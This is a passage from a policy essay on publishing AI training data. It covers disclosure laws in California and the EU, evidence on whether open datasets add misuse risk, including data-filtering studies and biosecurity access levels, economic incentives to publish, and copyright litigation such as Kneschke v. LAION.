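California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. But the law doesn't prescribe a template or require a list of crawled domains, and it sets no penalty of its own.

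The first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic described types of data, such as public web pages, licensed material and user data, without listing individual datasets. The law requires a high-level summary but doesn't define how much detail is enough, so it is hard to object to such broad statements.

xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, both in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case was pending. That ruling kept the law in force but didn't decide whether it is constitutional. Despite its objections in California, xAI has published EU summaries for at least two models, according to the AI Accountability Lab.

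### A summary compared with a dataset

The table compares what outsiders can learn from two kinds of disclosure, using Anthropic's summaries for its Claude models and the public records for Apertus 1.5 as examples. It also includes a perfectly completed EU template to distinguish gaps in a developer's answers from gaps in the template itself.

| Question | Claude summaries | EU template, perfectly completed | Apertus 1.5's data and records |
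|---|---|---|---|
| Was a given work used? | No answer | At most, whether its website was a major source | Usually answerable by searching the data |
| Did a benchmark leak into training? | No answer | At most, whether the developer used a dataset known to overlap with it | Usually answerable by searching the data |
| Can someone repeat the result? | No | No | Largely, given enough computing power |

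Reddit's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it is to find out whether a particular work was used in training. In 2025, Reddit sued the company for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. The AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. A list that included Reddit's domain would have helped Reddit, but an individual user still couldn't have told whether a particular comment was in the data. The AI Office won't settle such questions either, because the European Commission has ruled out checking whether specific works were used.

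This kind of evidence can matter in court. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, treats the questions about training as hypothetical because "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. A list of crawled domains might have supported that assumption, but only if the publisher's site was among Google's largest sources.

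With Apertus, a photographer can download the datasets and search them for a picture or its web address. The search can miss a picture because some links are dead, an edited copy may be hard to recognise, and the images used to train the borrowed tokenizer aren't included. But a thorough search that finds nothing is reasonable evidence that the Apertus team didn't use the picture. By contrast, a developer may have scraped a website even if it is missing from a summary's list of top domains.

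The EU template has no questions about benchmarks, but a dataset's name can still hint at overlap with them. If a summary listed Cambrian-7M, for example, outsiders would know from Wiedmann and colleagues' tests that about 2 per cent of its images closely match benchmark images, but not whether the developer had removed those images before training. For Apertus, they could run the same comparison on the actual training images. They could also look for reworded test questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3.

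Disclosure laws fall furthest short of open datasets when researchers want to repeat a result. OpenAI disclosed enough about CLIP's data for Xu and colleagues to attempt a reconstruction. OpenAI gave the number of image-text pairs, but the EU template would let a developer report only "1 million to 1 billion images". The template also doesn't require developers to explain how they chose what to keep from their own crawls, and it explicitly excludes data selection meant to improve a model's abilities. A developer could therefore comply fully today while revealing less about its method than OpenAI did in 2021.

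Another team could use the Apertus team's public repositories to repeat most of the training, except for the tokenizer and any images that have since disappeared. The repositories are far more detailed than the team's own EU summary, which, like any other EU summary, gives only a broad range for the number of images.

One clear advantage of summaries is that they apply to models whose developers would never release the data. For example, no open dataset can show people whether Google trained Gemini on their use of its products. The EU template requires Google to answer that question, and even a yes or no is useful.

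## Does publishing training data make misuse easier?

Anyone can obtain an open dataset, including people who mean harm, whereas a training-data summary leaves the data with the developer. Publishing a dataset could spread harmful or private material, help someone train a harmful model, or allow someone to tamper with it so that later users train on altered data. Misuse of image generators is well documented, but most of it depended on released weights and didn't require the training data. The case for restricting access is stronger for small, specialised datasets, especially in biology.

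### The test of added risk

Much of what an open dataset contains is already on the web, so the fact that someone could misuse it doesn't show that publishing it made matters worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for released weights that also works for data. It measures marginal, or added, risk: how far a release increases the danger beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. The test has six steps:

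1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk is without the release.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not compare this with what a web search would find.

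The misuse risk of publishing training data depends on what it gives a misuser beyond the open web and existing open-weight models. A link-only dataset adds no pictures to the web, but it gathers links to them in one place. Anyone could already have opened the résumés in CommonPool, for instance, but they would first have had to find thousands of separate websites. Hosting the files adds more risk because copies remain available after the owner deletes the original. This comparison matters less for the abuse images found in LAION-5B, because distributing them is illegal even if other copies exist.

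Kapoor and colleagues point out that the test doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Sexual deepfakes and abuse images

Stable Diffusion is the clearest case of open multimodal data contributing to a model that people later misused. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants studied more closely, 96 per cent targeted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented. Many of the descriptions pointed to sexual use, which the hosting sites forbid. The count excludes privately shared variants, and one download can produce any number of images.

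AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are also increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These totals include only the images the charity found and don't show which models produced them.

Sexual deepfakes existed before open-weight generators. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) dates open-source face-swapping tools to 2017 and links them to nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the added risk from open-weight generators to be considerable. These models made it much easier for people without technical skills to create sexual images of a specific person, and users could easily bypass any safeguards.

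Closed models have caused similar harm. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how users of the social network X generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with xAI's Grok in December 2025. The paper maps 11 kinds of technology that contribute to such abuse, including training datasets, open and closed models, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Keeping a dataset private therefore does little to prevent this kind of abuse if the company offers a capable model with weak safeguards.

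### How much is due to the data?

LAION-5B supplied part of what Stable Diffusion's developers needed, so it contributed somewhat to the deepfake variants of the model. But the people who made those variants started from trained weights. With only the dataset, they would have had to download a huge number of images and pay for a large training run.

The release of Flux, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs, also suggests that weights matter more than training data. The company published Flux's weights in August 2024 but not its training data, and Hawkins and colleagues found that people made deepfake variants faster after that. LAION-5B had been offline since the previous December, so withdrawing the dataset hadn't stopped the abuse. The comparison is imperfect because Flux was also a newer design, and its developers may have learned from earlier open projects.

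The contents of the data still affect what a model can do. Ding and colleagues cite a study of a 2019 "undressing" app that couldn't generate images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. This raises the question of whether developers could prevent abuse by removing certain pictures before training.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests a proposal to remove all images of children from training data. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detection methods, and the best found 94 per cent of the children. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6 per cent it missed would amount to millions of pictures. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, to measure how filtering affects models.

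Filtering the training data gave limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones, which users can modify after release. It also made the models worse at depicting harmless subjects related to children. For an open-weight generator, then, publishing the weights matters more for misuse than publishing the data, and even careful filtering doesn't make the weights safe to release.

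### Removing dangerous knowledge from text models

Filtering has worked better in text models, at least for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would continue to lack knowledge of it. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users of an open-weight model can undo that with fairly little further training.

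The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents about biology that could be misused. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In another, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

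To measure the effect safely, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right on the original test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

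The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject when trained on up to 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so filtering helps less when the information is easy to find. The experiment covered only fairly weak models and one subject.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. That could also explain why filtering images of children failed. These images are common and varied, and a generator can combine what it learns from them with other subjects.

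Their results also show that the most dangerous datasets to publish would be small collections already assembled by experts. Anyone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would need good text on the subject, and WMDP reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. An expert collection would save them much of that work. A general web dataset such as LAION-5B would help far less, because they would still have to find the relevant material and judge its quality.

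### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the training data before the open-weight release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent.

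According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in its broader training data and to security tasks in a later stage. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. The removal probably had a small effect because hacking draws on general programming skill, and the remaining coding tasks may have preserved much of the model's hacking ability.

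Moonshot's justification is a version of the added-risk test. It doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin also reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 per cent in Moonshot's testing. If these figures are right, the uncut model would have given attackers something new, while the released one gave them little they couldn't already get. Each such release also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small additions can still add up to a large increase in risk.

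Assessments of the added risk from open models can also change quickly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated that risk low for automated detection of software flaws, and knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. An open-weight model that solves 81 per cent of real exploitation tasks is a reason to reassess the risk.

Neither Moonshot nor *Deep Ignorance* filtered images or video, so their results are only indirect evidence about multimodal datasets. The results do show that the contents of training data can affect a model's dangerous abilities, greatly in specialised biology and less in hacking.

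### Tampering after release

Link-only datasets can be altered after release because the content behind a web address can change. The main safeguard is for the publisher to record a checksum, or fingerprint, of each original file, as DataComp's makers did. A checksum can't show whether a file was already harmful or misleading when the publisher collected it, so builders also need to check their sources. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends checking both the provenance and integrity of data used to train biological models.

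### The case for restricting access

Biology offers the best argument for keeping some data from the public. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that computing power and programming skill are now easy to obtain, while producing good data on pathogens takes money and expertise. Controlling the data may therefore prevent more harm than controlling other parts of the process. They cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on tasks involving certain viruses after their developers left data on those viruses out of training.

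Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the next level, data providers would manage and log access. The top three levels would require, in ascending order, accredited identities for users, approval for each use, and advance screening of users. The rules would apply only to newly created data, since restricting what is already public would achieve little. Regulators would lift the rules for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

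The proposal could even make some models more open, because a developer has less reason to withhold a model's weights if misusers can't get the data needed to make it dangerous. But the levels are preliminary. They assume that detailed measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for dangerous abilities, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from simpler data.

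This argument doesn't apply well to collections like LAION-5B. Their pictures and captions are mostly public already, and there is no known small subset that gives a model a uniquely dangerous skill. The argument applies better to new, specialised collections, including any images or video that record hazardous laboratory work in detail.

### Checking whether a filter worked

Advocates of open data can reply that restriction requires the public to trust claims it can't check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it or how they tested the result. Moonshot disclosed more than most by publishing scores with and without the filtering. But outsiders can test only the released model, so they can't verify the main comparison, as Maier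 notes. Moonshot also gave no information about the rest of its training data.

Researchers can search an open dataset for material that a filter missed, as they did with LAION-5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues list safety analysis among the intended uses of LAION-BVD. A detector's advertised accuracy cannot replace a search of the dataset itself, because a detector that finds 94 per cent of its targets in one collection may do worse in another.

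There is good reason to let someone inspect training data, but that doesn't require making it public. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes rules for biological content in AI models, recommends removing the most dangerous material from pretraining data, with an exception for researchers who verify the filtering. It would open a less dangerous category to verified scientists under institutional oversight. A developer can also publish the data it kept and withhold what it removed. Outsiders could then look for dangerous material that the filter missed, but they couldn't tell how much harmless material it had removed. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its code and models but withheld the filtered material as a precaution.

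### Options between open and closed

Several arrangements reduce the risk of misuse without hiding a dataset completely. Each makes some kinds of research harder to reproduce.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before release | Search and train on everything that remains | Nobody outside can repeat the filtering or rerun models trained on the unfiltered data |
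| Signed terms for research institutions | Approved researchers can search and train on the files | Everyone else must trust their results |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers can run code on data they can't take away | Reruns depend on the host's computers and rules |
| Search tool without bulk download | Look for a particular work or benchmark question | Nobody outside can rerun the training or compare methods on the data |

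Filtering harms reproducibility least when the builder does it before anyone trains on the data, because the published files are then the full training set. If the builder filters an existing dataset, researchers can no longer repeat earlier experiments on exactly the same data, as happened when Re-LAION replaced LAION-5B.

Signed terms, like those for LAION-BVD's video files, give approved groups the same stable copy, which makes their results easier to compare. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out that an agreement can specify when users lose access and give the provider legal recourse against misuse. But an agreement can't retrieve copies that a dishonest user has passed on. Bloomfield and colleagues also report that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to approve requests, and that scientists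 have complained of arbitrary decisions. They want fixed deadlines and a right of appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend secure research environments for the most sensitive data. Researchers send their code to the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing medical records in England. Some of these environments keep a public log of every job, which records the analysis better than most published papers do. But nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs, which would need expensive computing power. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers to take the trained weights out of the environment, so other groups couldn't test the model independently.

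A search tool is enough to find a photograph or a leaked test question, but one that returns only the closest matches can't show how common something is in the data. With only a search tool, researchers also couldn't remove part of the data and retrain, as Udandarao and colleagues did. A search tool can also make private material easier to find, so its operator would need to limit what people can search for and how often.

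For most web-scraped images, filtering before release is the best compromise because it preserves nearly all research uses. A secure environment is worth its higher cost for new data that would give someone intent on misuse something they couldn't get elsewhere.

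## Does publishing data weaken the incentive to produce it?

Companies that withhold training data sometimes cite misuse, but they also have commercial reasons. If rivals can copy a dataset for free, a company that sells models has less reason to pay for one. This argument is much weaker for chip makers and non-profits, which can gain more from publishing data than from keeping it. The people whose photos, videos and articles end up in the data usually don't decide whether it is published. The little direct evidence there is suggests that some of them contribute less once their work becomes training data.

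### Data as a competitive asset

OpenAI didn't explain how it had built GPT-4's dataset in its March 2023 report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." More recent explanations are similar. Anthropic said in response to the 2025 Transparency Index that many of the details requested were proprietary, and xAI is challenging California's disclosure law partly on trade-secret grounds.

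A rival can buy the same processors and read the same papers, but it can't buy examples that only one company has collected. Ai2's pointing data, for example, gave Molmo2 an edge over Gemini 3 Pro, but Ai2 published the data, so Google could now train on it too. Ai2 wouldn't lose any income, but a start-up selling video analysis might lose its customers if it published its data.

Secrecy has disadvantages as well. According to Baack, companies like OpenAI were more transparent before ChatGPT because openness helped them attract top researchers. Competitors of the leading American companies, such as DeepSeek, now use openness to reduce those companies' advantage. But DeepSeek publishes its weights and methods, not its training data, so a company can get much of this benefit without releasing a dataset.

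### When publishing pays

A simple rule for an owner deciding whether to publish a dataset is to do so if

*G* − *L* > *S*

*G* is what the owner gains from publishing. *L*, the added legal exposure, is the expected cost of claims that publication would bring. *S*, the advantage of secrecy, is what the owner would lose if rivals had the data too. The numbers below are invented and show, in millions of dollars, the same dataset held by three different owners.

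| Owner | Gains from publishing | Added legal exposure | Gains less exposure | Advantage of secrecy | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model seller | 10 | 15 | −5 | 50 | No |
| Chip maker | 60 | 15 | 45 | 20 | Yes |
| Non-profit | 40 | 5 | 35 | 2 | Yes |

A company that sells access to its models would gain some goodwill and perhaps a few recruits by publishing its training data, but it would give rivals the examples that set its product apart. A chip maker such as NVIDIA can sell more processors if free data lead more groups to train models, even if those models compete with its own. The benefit to a non-profit such as Ai2 is other people's research, which it and its funders value, rather than income. Ai2 calls the new science that open research makes possible the clearest measure of its value, and outsiders can't do that science if the dataset is private.

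On these numbers, lawsuits could stop the chip maker from publishing, but protection from lawsuits wouldn't persuade the model seller to start. If the chip maker's legal exposure rose from 15 to 45, its net gain would fall to 15, which is less than the 20 that secrecy is worth. Even with no legal exposure, the model seller would gain 10 from publishing and lose 50.

Keeping data secret also becomes less of an advantage as the data age. By 2023, an encoder trained on DataComp's public data outperformed OpenAI's CLIP, so CLIP's training pairs had probably lost most of their competitive value. OpenAI still hasn't released them, and fear of competition is no longer a good explanation. The company may see a legal risk in releasing them, or nothing to gain.

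Collecting a dataset is a separate decision from publishing it. Suppose the dataset in the table costs $30 million. The model seller will pay for it if it can keep the data private, because secrecy alone is worth $50 million. If a law forced the company to publish, it would lose $5 million from publication, so it would need to earn $35 million from the data to break even while its rivals used it too. It might well decide not to collect the dataset. The non-profit has reason to pay for a dataset it can publish, because publishing is worth $35 million to it, but a dataset it had to keep private would bring it little beyond better models of its own.

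Voluntary publication does little to weaken an owner's own incentive to produce data, since an owner that expects to lose from publishing can keep its data private. Compulsory publication could seriously weaken that incentive, but neither the EU nor California requires publication.

An open dataset can also discourage others from collecting similar data. A start-up that can use LAION's links has little reason to search the web for its own image-text pairs. It can spend the money it saves on data that nobody has collected yet, so this isn't necessarily a loss.

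### Closed companies' use of open data

Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, also helped fund LAION-5B, along with Hugging Face and a firm called Doodlebot. This gave Stability AI a training set for its generator, but the data was also available to everyone else. Google trained its closed generator Imagen on LAION-400M combined with private datasets. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Microsoft's multimodal model KOSMOS-1 among those trained on LAION-5B.

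Open projects have gained from companies too. LAION filtered its image-text pairs with CLIP, which OpenAI had released for free, and Molmo2 uses an encoder from Google.

Google trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, which left the dataset just as useful to everyone else. But Google also used private data that LAION didn't have. An open dataset can therefore help a closed company stay ahead of groups that have only the open data. The publisher also takes on burdens that the company avoids. Researchers audited LAION's datasets and a photographer sued LAION, while nobody outside Google could inspect the private part of Imagen's data.

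If this kind of use discouraged dataset builders, they might stop publishing or tighten their terms. LAION still publishes datasets, but it forbids commercial use of LAION-BVD, which it didn't do with LAION-5B. That could be a response to companies that use open data and share nothing in return, but the legal risk of copying videos from YouTube would explain it equally well. Such a ban is hard to enforce against a company that doesn't disclose what it trained on.

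### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION in 2023. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software had downloaded his agency's preview of one of his photos to check whether the picture matched its description, although the agency's website banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION published the link and the description but not the picture, so the case is only about the download. These facts come from CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

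The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. The case was about copying an image to build a dataset, not training a model or generating pictures (IPWatchdog, *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception*, 2024).

Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court agreed with him that LAION had copied the photo without permission. But it found that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed the copying. Both concern text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information.

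| | Section 44b | Section 60d |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it? | Anyone, including companies | Non-commercial research organisations |
| Can the owner opt out? | Yes, but only in machine-readable form | No |
| Must the user pay the owner? | No | No |

Section 44b didn't help Kneschke because the agency had written its ban in ordinary language, and he hadn't shown that software could interpret it in 2021. heise online's *AI Training* quotes the judges as saying that a program able to compare pictures with descriptions could not necessarily evaluate long terms of use. The outcome could differ for a download made today, since current language models can read such terms easily.

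The ruling on section 60d matters more for open data. The court treated building the dataset as scientific research, even though companies can use the result, because free availability to everyone is part of the open-source approach. LAION didn't lose the research exception by publishing the dataset. The exception covers LAION's own copying, but a company that downloads the same pictures from LAION's links makes new copies and would presumably have to rely on section 44b and respect any valid opt-outs.

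The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the question was whether the law justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer replied that the comparison was a textbook example of data mining because it produced the information that a picture and its text matched.

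Because German copyright law rests on an EU directive, the judges must send any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as "poised" to do so. The German court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers questions, the dispute could go on for a long time.

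Szpunar's November opinion in the case between Like Company and Google gives some idea of how the EU court might answer. He considered the questions about training hypothetical but answered them anyway. He concluded that the exception for text and data mining generally covers AI training, and that this doesn't unreasonably harm rightsholders. Developers still need lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites (KIberblick, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). The opinion isn't binding, but the court often follows such opinions.

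### Why visible data are easier to sue over

A developer that publishes its training data gives claimants evidence that a secretive competitor withholds. Kneschke could sue because anyone can search LAION's dataset for a particular picture, while Like Company had no comparable record to support its claim about Gemini's training.

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that the threat of litigation is a common explanation for why developers now share less about their training data. This applies to public-interest groups as well as companies. The history of the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of English text that the research group EleutherAI published in 2020, helps explain their caution. One part, Books3, consisted of books from a piracy site, and the Danish group Rights Alliance had it taken down in 2023. By 2024 the whole Pile had disappeared from its original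 site, though copies continued to circulate. A legal demand also led to the withdrawal of the video dataset WebVid-10M.

Secrecy doesn't protect companies completely. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, pointing to its use of the Pile, a public dataset. The lawsuit also exposed private datasets. When the company agreed a year later to pay $1.5 billion to settle, the case centred on books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries.

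Claimants can also use a model's outputs as evidence. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports on a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, against the AI music company Suno. The Munich court found infringements involving six compositions, both in training and in the songs Suno's model produced. It held that the model itself contained copies because users could get the originals back out. A British court had taken the opposite view in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI. Such evidence is available only for works that a model has memorised well enough to reproduce.

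The Munich ruling could also affect open video datasets. The court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. LAION-BVD's builders also took almost all their videos from YouTube, using a residential proxy network. If a court considered their method unlawful, the German research exception might not protect them, because it also covers only works that the user can lawfully access.

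### Openly licensed datasets

Builders can avoid much of this risk by using only works whose licences allow it. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners, including Hugging Face and the US Library of Congress, released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of such text. The work was slow because people had to check the material by hand. Models trained on the dataset performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2, which was then two years old.

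*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* lists other obstacles, such as unreliable metadata and the cost of digitising printed works. Incorrect metadata can undermine the whole approach, because if someone uploads another person's photo and labels it as free to use, the photographer still hasn't given permission.

Similar image and video datasets exist, but they are much smaller than LAION's. CommonCanvas, a 2023 project, collected about 70 million images, just over 1 per cent of the number of pairs in LAION-5B. The images have Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on stated conditions. In human ratings, an image generator trained on this collection did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2. But most of the images had no usable captions, so the team generated captions with BLIP-2, a model trained partly on images from LAION-400M.

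Hugging Face's FineVideo (2024) contains around 43,000 openly licensed YouTube videos, about 3,400 hours in total. LAION-BVD stores about 4,000 times as many hours of video. Openly licensed images may be enough to train a competitive image generator, but no openly licensed video collection is close to LAION-BVD in size.

### Photographers and publishers

The most direct evidence on creators comes from Unsplash, a stock-photo site with about six million pictures. In the summer of 2020, it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for AI research and allowed commercial use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) compares contributors whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not. Contributors with pictures in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. The variety and novelty of their contributions also changed,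 which could affect the supply of future training data.

Lost sales are unlikely to be the main reason, because Unsplash already let people use its photos for free. Some contributors may have objected to AI training itself. The release came before image generators were widely available, so photographers might react more strongly today. But the study compares people whose work was in a published dataset with those whose work was not, so it can't show whether the first group would have reacted differently if Unsplash had supplied the same pictures privately to one AI company.

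Training data could become a new source of income for professionals. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles in AI products. But most prices are secret and AI companies rarely name the sources of the data they license, so outsiders can't tell how big the market is or how much of the money reaches photographers and writers.

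Open datasets could undercut this market, since a company has less reason to pay for pictures it can find through a free list. But a licence can offer full-size files and protection from lawsuits, which LAION's links don't. LAION's software, for example, downloaded only a preview of Kneschke's photo. Bria AI says it trains only on licensed data, which suggests that at least one company is willing to pay. A dataset of private photographs that nobody has licensed or published would also keep its value, no matter how many web images LAION lists.

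Many websites are starting to block crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It reported that more than a million customers had already chosen to block them, and it started testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers for access. In the webinar with Baack, Kasia Odrozek linked these restrictions to a broader decline in the sharing of large training datasets, which used to be common and is now rare.

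Publishing datasets is probably not the main cause of the restrictions, since website owners have other reasons to block AI companies, including the cost of serving crawlers and the loss of readers to chatbots. But the restrictions may hurt open projects most. A large company can pay a publisher for access, while projects that rely on Common Crawl's free archive lose whatever its crawler can no longer reach.

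Publishers may have more bargaining power when chatbots fetch their articles than when developers train models on them. Szpunar treats retrieving an article to answer a user's question, but not training on it, as an online use of a press publication, which EU law lets publishers control in some circumstances. If the court agrees, publishers could earn more from live access to their websites than from articles already in training datasets.

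Some open projects try to give creators a say in how their data is used. Odrozek described one example, the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where data providers choose who can use their data, for what purpose and on what terms. This could lead people to contribute material that they would never put in an unrestricted dataset. However, researchers may have to accept different conditions for every collection they combine.

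### Who pays for open data now

LAION-BVD relied heavily on public money. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge six grants from Germany's federal research ministry, four from EU programmes, and support from the German Research Foundation. They used publicly funded supercomputers, including JUWELS and JUPITER in Germany and LEONARDO in Italy. Hugging Face provided storage, and a philanthropic fund supported one of the researchers. Several of the grants pay for broader research programmes, so the list doesn't show what the dataset cost.

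Public funders have no product for a rival to copy, and they get more for their money when more people use the data. But supercomputer time is more useful for producing some kinds of data than others. It can run the models that generate captions like LAION-BVD's, but Molmo's captions required paying people to describe images aloud. Even at 60 seconds per image, describing Molmo's 712,000 images took almost 12,000 hours of speech.

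A chip maker can fund open data without producing it. In August 2025, NVIDIA committed $77 million and the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to Ai2 for open multimodal models that scientists can use. NVIDIA's contribution fits the reasoning behind the table's chip maker row, since researchers who build on those models will need processors.

There is still almost no direct evidence of how publication affects what developers spend on data. Ai2 published the data for its first Molmo models and then paid for five more human-annotated datasets for Molmo2, so publishing didn't stop it from funding more. This is weak evidence about companies that depend on selling models. The new disclosure laws won't settle the question because they require only summaries. A good test would compare spending on similar datasets before and after a company started publishing them, but companies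 rarely disclose what they spend on individual datasets.
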